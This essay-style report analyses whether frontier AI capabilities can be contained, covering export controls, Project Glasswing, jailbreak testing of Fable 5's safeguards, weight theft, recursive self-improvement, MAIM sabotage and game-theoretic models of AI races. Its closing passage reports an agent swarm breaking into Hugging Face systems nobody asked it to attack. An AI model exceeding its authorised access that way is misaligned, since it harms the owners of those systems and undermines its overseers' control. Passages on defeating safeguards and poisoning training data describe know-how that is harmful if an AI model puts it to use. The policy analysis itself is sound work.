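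Export controls appear to have delayed Chinese developers so far, but they have not contained any capability. Chinese companies short of chips have still matched successive American models within months. Nobody knows how much of their lag the controls caused, because these newer and poorer companies might have trailed anyway. The evidence of delay would be stronger if the lag grew after February 2027 among companies that had relied on rented foreign chips, but not among those with enough chips at home. Evidence of containment would require some important capability to stay out of Chinese developers' reach for years. The controls do even less to keep a capability from terrorists, who can download a Chinese model once its developer has published it.

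### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had trained Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could reshape cybersecurity. The company withheld the model from the public and created Project Glasswing to give access to organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The stated aim was to give defenders "a head start", so the project should be judged as an attempt at delay rather than permanent containment.

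In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, written for Epoch AI, Ho (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though it was less clear how much it helped people find them. Even at the start, Anthropic was not the only company whose model was a large advance in hacking. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, was much weaker than Mythos Preview at developing exploits, but it also did far better than earlier models on the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

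About 50 organisations had access at first. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), by early June they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity security flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. The figure counts flaws found, whether or not they were repaired, so it shows that defenders used the head start but not how much safer it made anyone.

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. It released a related model, Mythos 5, to a restricted group. Three days later a US government order led the company to disable both models for every customer. Restoring access to Fable 5 took about two weeks, according to Fortune (2026).

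Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of attempts by the company, governments and outside testers to defeat Fable's safeguards. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. The government had apparently learned of a narrower technique, but Anthropic said it had uncovered only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company suspected that no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and it acknowledged complaints that the safeguards blocked too many legitimate requests. The safeguards probably made misuse harder, but Anthropic had an interest in defending its product, and testers cannot show that nobody will find a better method.

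Over the summer, open-weight models were still well behind. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months, but warned that this did not predict whether open models would repeat the advances that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. One of the institute's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. NIST, the American standards agency, found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of this test on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

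Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. In December, the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it was the first open-weight model to perform comparably to Mythos 5 in hacking tests on three new simulated networks. According to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026), Kimi completed the attack on a small company's network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed the hardest test, which two newer OpenAI models had completed. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42, and the testers did not have to remove any safeguards.

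Ten attempts are too few to show that the two models are equally good. If Mythos 5's true success rate were 40 per cent, it would still have about a one-in-six chance of succeeding no more than twice in ten attempts. The simulated networks also had no human defenders, so neither result shows that the models could break into a well-defended company. The comparison is still much better evidence than general benchmark scores, because both models attempted the same attacks.

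If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April model, then Mythos Preview stayed ahead of open-weight models for no more than about seven or eight months. Earlier trends suggested a longer lead. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, so it had abilities in April that were expected at the frontier in November. Open models, four to seven months behind the frontier, would then have matched it between March and June 2027. The comparison is rough because the two measurements cover somewhat different hacking skills, but the leap in capability did not give defenders correspondingly more time.

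The restriction delayed wider access to the capability, but the length of the delay depends on what Anthropic would have done otherwise. If it had published the weights in April, anyone could have had the capability about seven months earlier. If it had offered the model in April as an ordinary service, with safeguards like those it introduced in June, attackers would have had two more months to look for ways around them, and rivals two more months to distil the model. Kimi would probably have caught up at about the same time whether the service began in April or June, unless distillation would have helped it. A record of successful attacks using open models, before and after November, would be better evidence of the delay's value than test scores.

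### Protecting weights from theft

Keeping Mythos Preview from the public would have achieved little if someone had stolen and published the weights. Meta lost control of LLaMA, an early language model, this way in 2023. It offered the weights to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download.

The leading closed models have far fewer authorised holders. If a recent one had leaked publicly, an open copy would have matched it immediately, but the best open models still trail the best closed ones by months. This is good evidence that companies have kept their best weights from the public, but weak evidence that they have kept them from foreign intelligence agencies, because a state that stole a model might use it secretly without changing the published lag.

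Distillation could explain why a rival model performed unexpectedly well or called itself Claude, so neither would prove that the weights had been stolen. Investigators would need evidence from the company's systems, a prosecution or a defector, or a copy of the weights to compare with the original.

Hendrycks and colleagues think companies can protect their weights from well-funded terrorists and from employees who want to release them on principle, but consider protection against a superpower implausible. Blocking every route its spies could use could take years of extreme effort. It would also mean removing many of the researchers American companies depend on, since Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most leading companies. Despite its better security, a company might then lose its lead because its research staff was weaker.

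Even perfect security for one model's weights cannot stop other developers from building the same capability. Someone who cannot steal Anthropic's weights can still download Kimi K3.1 Pro. A delay of several months requires good security, because theft could end it in a day, but security cannot extend the delay beyond the time other developers need to build and publish an equivalent model.

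## Whether the first developer can stop everyone else

Chip controls and security slow rivals by withholding what they need. A leading developer with a powerful enough AI system might be able to contain the capability by stopping every rival directly, for instance by disabling their data centres or threatening any government that carried on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough for its holder to dominate the world.

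The argument that AI could give someone this advantage has three steps: AI speeds up AI research, this turns a small lead into a large one, and the leader uses the large lead to gain military or economic control before anyone can respond. All three steps have to hold, and the evidence for them gets weaker from the first to the last.

### AI research that speeds itself up

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an extreme version of the first step, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI repeatedly improves itself without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that matches a world-class researcher and works 100 times as fast. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold overall, a decade of AI development would take a year.

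Nobody is known to have reached that point, but AI already does much of the work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents were completing 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models.

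Measures of activity can exaggerate how much AI speeds up progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Coding is also only part of research, and the slower parts limit the overall gain.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the acceleration. If it caused just over half of the increase, AI made progress about one and a half times as fast, rather than twice as fast. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but much of its evidence had several plausible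 interpretations, and both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine them.

AI systems still struggle with work that can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers, and says this acceleration may not extend to other work. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The first step is therefore well supported if it means a moderate speed-up, but a tenfold speed-up would probably require AI to take over much of that judgement too.

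### From faster research to a larger lead

Faster research does not by itself make a lead last longer. Suppose one developer is four months behind another. When either reaches a first threshold, its AI doubles the speed of its research. When it reaches a second threshold, 12 months further on at the original speed, its research becomes ten times as fast as it was originally. The table measures progress in months of work at the original speed, starting from the first threshold.

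| Months since the leader reached the first threshold | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 6 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 52 | 12 | 40 |

After ten months, the leader is 40 months of ordinary progress ahead. But the follower has now reached the second threshold, four months after the leader did, and its own research is about to become ten times as fast. The lead is far more valuable than before, but the leader still has only four months to use it.

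The lead lasts longer if the leader has something the follower lacks. If a shortage of chips limited the follower to a fivefold speed-up at the second threshold, it would need eight months to make the progress that the leader had made in four, and its lag would grow to eight months. A leader that kept its best models private would also leave followers with less to copy. Theft of the weights would shorten the lead, because the follower would then have the automated researchers too.

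Progress sped up in 2026, but the measured lag of open-weight models was still a matter of months. That is evidence against a runaway lead so far, although unreleased models could hide part of the lead. Anthropic and OpenAI are both automating their research, so neither is the only one with that advantage. If the lag kept growing as the leaders automated more of their work, that would be much better evidence for the second step.

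### Turning a lead into control

To stop a rival state by force, the leader would need weapons or economic power that the rival could not resist. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of military advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could overwhelm its rivals with cyberattacks or drones, but the rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly" would remove their ability to retaliate, for example through sensors that reveal submarines or effective missile defence.

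*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives an example of how this might happen. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030, the field would gain a century of progress by 2040. By then, the United States would not yet have deployed the last of its 12 planned Columbia-class submarines, whose value as a deterrent depends on being hard to find. The paper presents this as an illustration and stresses that nobody has good measurements of how much AI speeds up science.

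The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that AI is unlikely to overcome nuclear deterrence. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear state, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to succeed, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack, so even a superintelligent planner could not reliably estimate the chances of success. The defender could also add decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop someone from smuggling in a bomb.

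Wealth would not be enough either. Fearon points to North Korea, whose economy is tiny beside those of China, South Korea and the United States, but whose nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. The first developer would also have to manufacture new weapons and train soldiers to use them, which could easily take longer than a lead of a few months.

This is a strong argument against conquest, but a leader that only wanted to stop a rival's AI project would not need to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons. Repeatedly sabotaging the project's data centres without leaving proof of who did it might be enough. The rival could threaten nuclear escalation if it considered the project vital, but that threat would be less believable after an unexplained software failure than after an invasion. Fearon also accepts that a state able to disable an enemy's military networks while protecting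 its own could gain a great deal in the short run. States without nuclear weapons would have less protection.

A company has no army, so it would probably need a government's help to take the third step. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that the American government could buy the capability from a company, and that foreign governments may assume the two have close ties even when they don't. For example, Chinese military researchers regarded Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American power after its program AlphaGo learned to play the board game Go better than any human.

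### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. It had the kind of lead that the argument describes but did not stop its main rival from catching up.

The United States first sought an agreement to stop other countries from building atomic bombs. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy production, from uranium mines onward, and could inspect any country. No state could use its veto in the Security Council to escape punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

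The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban and destroy the weapons before agreeing on controls. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have had to open their territory and stop their programme while the Americans still had the bombs and the knowledge of how to make them. In December the United Nations commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent. Better terms might not have helped, because Stalin had already made the bomb a top priority.

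Some people wanted to use force. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell as another advocate of preventive strikes, though he mostly argued for threatening war to make the Soviet Union accept international control.

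The American government had practical reasons to refuse. It had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948, and few aircraft that could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself bring surrender. The Soviet army might have overrun much of western Europe in response. The United States had also sent most of its wartime forces home, and many Americans would have considered an unprovoked attack immoral.

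American officials also did not know how little time they had. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one the following month, and the United States learned of the test only afterwards, when one of its aircraft collected radioactive dust. Even milder coercion had limited success, since the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin for almost a year while the United States still had a monopoly on the bomb.

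This history is good evidence that a leader may be unwilling to use its lead, or may misjudge how long the lead will last. It is weaker evidence that an AI leader would be unable to stop others. Sabotaging computers would kill far fewer people than bombing cities, so a government might be more willing to do it. Large data centres are also easier to find than the secret Soviet laboratories were. But China and Russia could now retaliate with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union did not yet have. The Americans also had a four-year lead, much longer than the current lead in AI.

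### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A leader can contain its rivals by force only if the three steps hold, but a rival's government could start a war to prevent this if it believes they might hold, even if it is wrong. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, stresses in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that what leaders believe and expect matters more for stability than what the technology can do.

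Hendrycks and colleagues think this fear could keep the peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, states sabotage any rival project that comes close to dominance, because its success would threaten them whether the rival controlled its AI or lost control of it. Each state expects this sabotage and so refrains from seeking dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the great powers are already in this situation.

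A state would start with espionage against a rival's AI project. It could then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performed poorly for no apparent reason. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants would come next, followed by missile strikes on data centres and, in the worst case, threats against targets unrelated to AI. If the prospect of this escalation deterred every state, it would delay the capability for all of them rather than confine it to one. Its success would depend on four conditions.

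**Visibility.** States have to know when a rival is close to dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could spy on most AI companies using only an unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging service. But spies would also have to interpret what they found, and even METR, with Anthropic's cooperation, could not say with confidence how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Pruet and colleagues add that important scientific discoveries might take place inside a data centre with almost no outward sign. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, eventually by AI systems that would examine a project's code and report only whether it complied with the rules. Inspections could help, but only at sites the other side knew about.

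**Vulnerability.** Sabotage can stop a developer only if the developer can't defend against it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. Mueller lists other defences, including concealment, deception and spare facilities in allied countries. A developer can also keep copies of its weights in many places, so losing a data centre might set the project back by months without ending it. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a rival could threaten something else the state valued. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

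A state can be deterred only if it knows what would provoke an attack. Fully automated AI research is an obvious candidate, but automation is arriving gradually, with no clear point at which the share of tasks automated, such as 46 per cent, becomes too high. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that threats are safer when they enforce well-defined safety standards that someone has violated. Without such standards, each government decides for itself when it feels threatened. Mueller warns that precise limits also show a rival how far it can safely go.

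Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spell out the steps of escalation and to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. That would reduce misunderstandings, but governments would still have to agree on where the danger begins, which depends partly on how AI improves. Pruet and colleagues reason that a trailing state has little to gain from attacking if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, but has a strong incentive to attack if one advance could suddenly give its rival a decisive advantage.

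Attacking a rival's AI project is a workable way to stop it only if the attack doesn't lead to a wider war. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities and developing better cyberattacks, so that states seldom need missiles. They cite Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet did not start a war, but Iran was much weaker than the United States and Israel, the countries widely believed to be responsible. Iran also went on enriching uranium. A great power could retaliate much more heavily, and if sabotage only delayed its project, the attacker would have to attack again and risk retaliation each time.

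Secret attacks are less likely to start a war because the victim may not know whom to blame. Mueller observes that this also makes them harder to deter. If an attack takes few resources and is easy to deny, a state may try it even if it has little chance of success, so limited sabotage could become common without preventing anyone from reaching dominance.

Mueller also thinks China might not want to attack. It might prefer to let American companies take the lead, then copy their discoveries and put them to better use. This is plausible because Chinese developers rely on American models, and sabotage would damage something they learn from. MAIM may therefore better describe how states would behave if they feared imminent domination than how they behave now.

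### How a leader could promise restraint

A leader could also try to remove the fear itself. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. In their model, the adversary must choose between attacking early and waiting to find out what kind of state it faces. If one also allows for doubt about whether the leader will ever gain the advantage, attacking is the better choice when:

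q × a × V > c

Here q is the chance that the leader gains a decisive advantage, a is the chance that it would then use that advantage against the adversary, V is what the adversary would lose if it did, and c is what the adversary would lose by fighting a preventive war. Suppose V is 100 and c is 20. If the adversary is certain that the leader will succeed, it attacks when it puts a above 20 per cent. If it puts q at only 50 per cent, that threshold rises to 40 per cent. The leader therefore needs to provide less reassurance when its success is in doubt, which is why Patell and Guest consider restraint more feasible in realistic conditions than in the worst case.

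The calculation assumes that an early attack would certainly stop the leader. If the attack had only a 50% chance of working, both percentages would double.

A leader's promises of restraint are hard to believe because a decisive advantage would increase what it could gain by breaking them. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 from domination and lose 30 in reputation by breaking its word. It would promise restraint, wait until it was strong enough, and then break the promise for a net gain of 70. The penalty would have to be at least 100 to stop it. Giving up 30 in advance to show good faith would not make the promise believable either, because an aggressive government would willingly accept that loss to avoid an early attack. Patell and Guest use the term "power shift problem" for the difficulty of making today's penalties matter to a state that later becomes much more powerful.

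A second difficulty is called the type shift problem. As with disarmament, a new government may not share its predecessor's intentions, and even the same leaders may become more aggressive once domination is within reach. The Soviet Union faced a similar problem with the Baruch Plan, which relied on the Americans to disarm later.

A leader could make its promise more believable by giving up some of its freedom to act. Patell and Guest suggest requiring Congress to be consulted before any first strike, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American AI systems should behave. More ambitiously, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked another state, the host country could destroy the chips. But losing them might be too small a penalty to deter an attack,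 and a sufficiently powerful aggressor might seize them.

The first developer's strongest promise would be to make aggression impossible, for example by training every AI system to refuse to help with it. Developers can't yet make refusals fully reliable, and anyone with the weights can cheaply remove them. Adversaries would also need proof that no secret system existed and that current systems would not help build a successor without the restriction. This proof could reveal how the systems work and help rivals catch up.

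Hendrycks and the researcher Adam Khoja argue that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest agree that complete reassurance would be very hard to provide, but think partial reassurance could still prevent a war. The reassurance might not have to last indefinitely. If adversaries expect to catch up, they need only believe that the leader will not use superintelligence against them before then, which is easier to believe when the lead is shorter.

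## Why competitors find it hard to hold back

A leader that cannot safely stop its rivals could slow or stop its own work instead. The usual objection is "if we stop, they will do it anyway." Governments and companies both use this argument, which has three premises:

1. The rival is able to develop the capability.
2. The rival will develop it whatever we do.
3. If the rival develops it, we gain nothing by having held back.

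### Testing the premises

The fear that a rival will develop a capability first is sometimes mistaken. Many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The German army had decided in 1942 that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and in late 1944 American investigators found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left Los Alamos, but almost everyone else stayed, even though many of them no longer had their original reason for being there.

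Chinese AI developers have repeatedly matched American models within months, so the assumption that a rival would develop the capability anyway is much safer in their case. But part of their progress comes from American models, and that part might slow down if American companies did.

The second premise treats a rival's plans as fixed. The Soviet Union made the bomb a top priority only after the United States had used it, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race too. If both sides act on the premise, they therefore make it true. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that if Beijing doubts it can control frontier models, it may instead prefer to put good-enough AI into hardware, from barracks to factories. This is speculation, as is the assumption that China will race whatever happens.

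The third premise depends on how the harm arises. As in the earlier example of irrevocable deployment, a developer gains by holding back if its own system would add to the harm. The risk also grows with the number of developers. If each of ten developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will release a dangerous system. Bostrom and others call this the unilateralist's curse, because the least cautious developer decides for everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Most of them could not train a frontier model, so the number that matters today is much smaller, but having one fewer developer still reduces the risk.

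### Two games with different answers

Suppose two developers each decide whether to hold back or race. Each cell of the table lists the first developer's payoff, then the second's. A developer that races alone wins outright, and if both race, neither gains much.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| We race | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two developers deciding whether to race or hold back face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing if the other holds back (5 instead of 3) and also if the other races (1 instead of 0). So both race and get 1, though each would get 3 if both held back. Trust alone doesn't solve the problem, because even a developer certain that the other will hold back does better by racing. They need a penalty for racing, or repeated dealings in which each can punish the other later.

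Now suppose that whenever anyone races, there is a 50 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Every payoff that involves racing falls by half:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| We race | 2.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. We now do better by holding back if the rival does, but by racing if the rival races. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, we should hold back when:

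3p > 2.5p + 0.5(1 − p)

This is true when p is above one half, so reassurance can change what a developer does.

With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the chance of disaster passes 40 per cent, since racing alone is then worth less than 3. But both sides have to believe the danger is that high. If we put the chance at 50 per cent and the rival puts it at 10, the rival expects 4.5 from racing alone and 0.9 from racing against us, so it races whatever we do. Knowing this, we race too. A government that wants mutual restraint may therefore have to convince its rival both that the technology is dangerous and that the government will keep its promises.

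The answer also depends on how bad it is to lose. In the tables, a rival's victory is worth no more than a disaster. If losing to a rival whose AI proved safe were worth 2, or 1 after allowing for the chance of disaster, we would do better in the second game by holding back even if the rival raced.

According to *Against racing to AGI*, the usual case for racing assumes a prisoner's dilemma. The paper rejects that assumption because it underestimates the dangers of racing and exaggerates the prize. Some company leaders talk as if they were in a stag hunt. When asked in January 2026 if he would support a pause that all his competitors joined, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered, "I think so" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.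 These answers do not settle which game they are in, because players in a prisoner's dilemma would also rather everyone stopped than everyone raced.

### A model in which speed costs safety

Developers can also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

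Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the losing team as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, they all choose the same safety level. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

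s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. More teams and greater enmity both reduce safety. A higher μ increases it, because a high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Putting μ = 2 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

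| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In one model of an AI race, knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows a rival is close has a stronger reason to cut corners on safety. When every team's capability is known to all, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, where e measures how bad a team considers a rival's win. With e = 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of only 0.3.

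However, extra teams reduce the danger if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five. This is because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents. When both μ and e are low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

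### What later models changed

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once and cannot respond to the others. *To regulate or not* (2019) models the race over many rounds and distinguishes races that will end soon from those that will take longer. In this model, safe development is slower and costs more, but a developer that ignores safety bears the risk itself, so it has more reason to be careful than if everyone shared the disaster.

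*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that can watch each other and decide when to stop development for good. Each firm weighs the proportional gain in profit from further development against the risk of disaster. Suppose another month of work would permanently raise a firm's profits by 3 per cent. If that month carries a 2 per cent chance of ending the whole industry, the firm continues. If the chance is 4 per cent, it would rather stop, provided that its rival stops too. If both firms are rational and each sees at once when the other stops, neither goes much beyond the point where the risk outweighs the gain. If they find out slowly enough, both may race until disaster strikes.

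Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. Every equilibrium (a set of choices that neither firm wants to change alone) ends in disaster when trust is low, but two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever when it is high. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to wait to see if the other stops first.

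Their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), allows firms to slow down and speed up again. It assumes that safety research advances at a steady rate and that disaster is possible only while the best AI is ahead of that research. Of the two strategies, racing and pacing, only racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low, and only pacing is when the danger is high. In between, the firms could settle into either one.

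Suppose racing would raise two competing firms' profits by 30 per cent a year, while keeping pace with safety research would raise them by 15 per cent. Both firms would then be better off keeping pace if racing carried a risk of disaster above roughly 15 per cent a year, but they may still race if neither trusts the other. This calculation counts only the firms' lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that keeping pace would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about losses to everyone else.

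Pacing becomes harder if firms can hide their progress, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, knowledge increases the danger, because teams learn how close the race is but can respond only by cutting safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish cheating and reward restraint. Openness therefore helps most when companies can enforce restraint. Today's leading companies keep stronger models in-house than they release, and this kind of secrecy makes pacing harder.

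### Biological weapons after 1969

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stockpile destroyed, without requiring any other state to do the same. The decision was largely self-interested. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its officers doubted the value of weapons that work slowly and depend on the wind. The biologist Matthew Meselson also warned officials that perfecting a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mostly help poorer states copy it.

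The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one institute, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme existed and ordered it to end.

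The Soviet Union did do it anyway, but the third premise was still false. The United States lost little by giving up weapons it hardly needed, and it stopped producing designs and training specialists that other countries might have acquired. More than 180 states have since joined the convention. But the American example did not persuade the Soviet Union, the state that mattered most. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed the Americans were hiding their own programme. The unilateral American promise, which nobody could check, did not turn the contest into a stag hunt.

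### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria of a kind that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents, and Berg postponed the experiment when colleagues warned that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. Other genetic research continued.

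About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research, with precautions that matched the estimated danger. These included using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules based on these precautions in 1976, then relaxed many of them over the following years as the dangers came to seem smaller.

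No one is known to have broken the 1974 moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments. It lasted only seven months, covered few experiments, and applied to researchers who depended on the same journals and public funders. Anyone who broke it would have gained little, because nobody would have published the work. Restraint became harder when money was at stake. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, competing to clone the rat insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the National Institutes of Health had not yet approved. The moratorium also did not bind everyone with the necessary skills. Soviet leaders had created an organization called Biopreparat partly to apply genetic engineering to weapons.

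In both cases, the people who held back lost little by doing so and could see an alternative, such as nuclear deterrence or safer experiments a few months later. South Africa also gave up its bombs once its government no longer wanted them. Restraint failed where a state wanted the weapons, could work in secret, and believed its rival was cheating.

Frontier AI companies meet few of these conditions. They would lose far more revenue by holding back than Berg's colleagues did, and they keep their methods secret. But they are few and need large data centres, so a short, limited slowdown with outside monitoring is more likely to work than the Soviet case suggests.

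### Amodei's proposals

Amodei argued in an earlier essay that even a substantial slowdown was untenable, because the formula for powerful AI was so simple and authoritarian countries would keep going. By September 2026, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he was convinced that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over computers across the internet.

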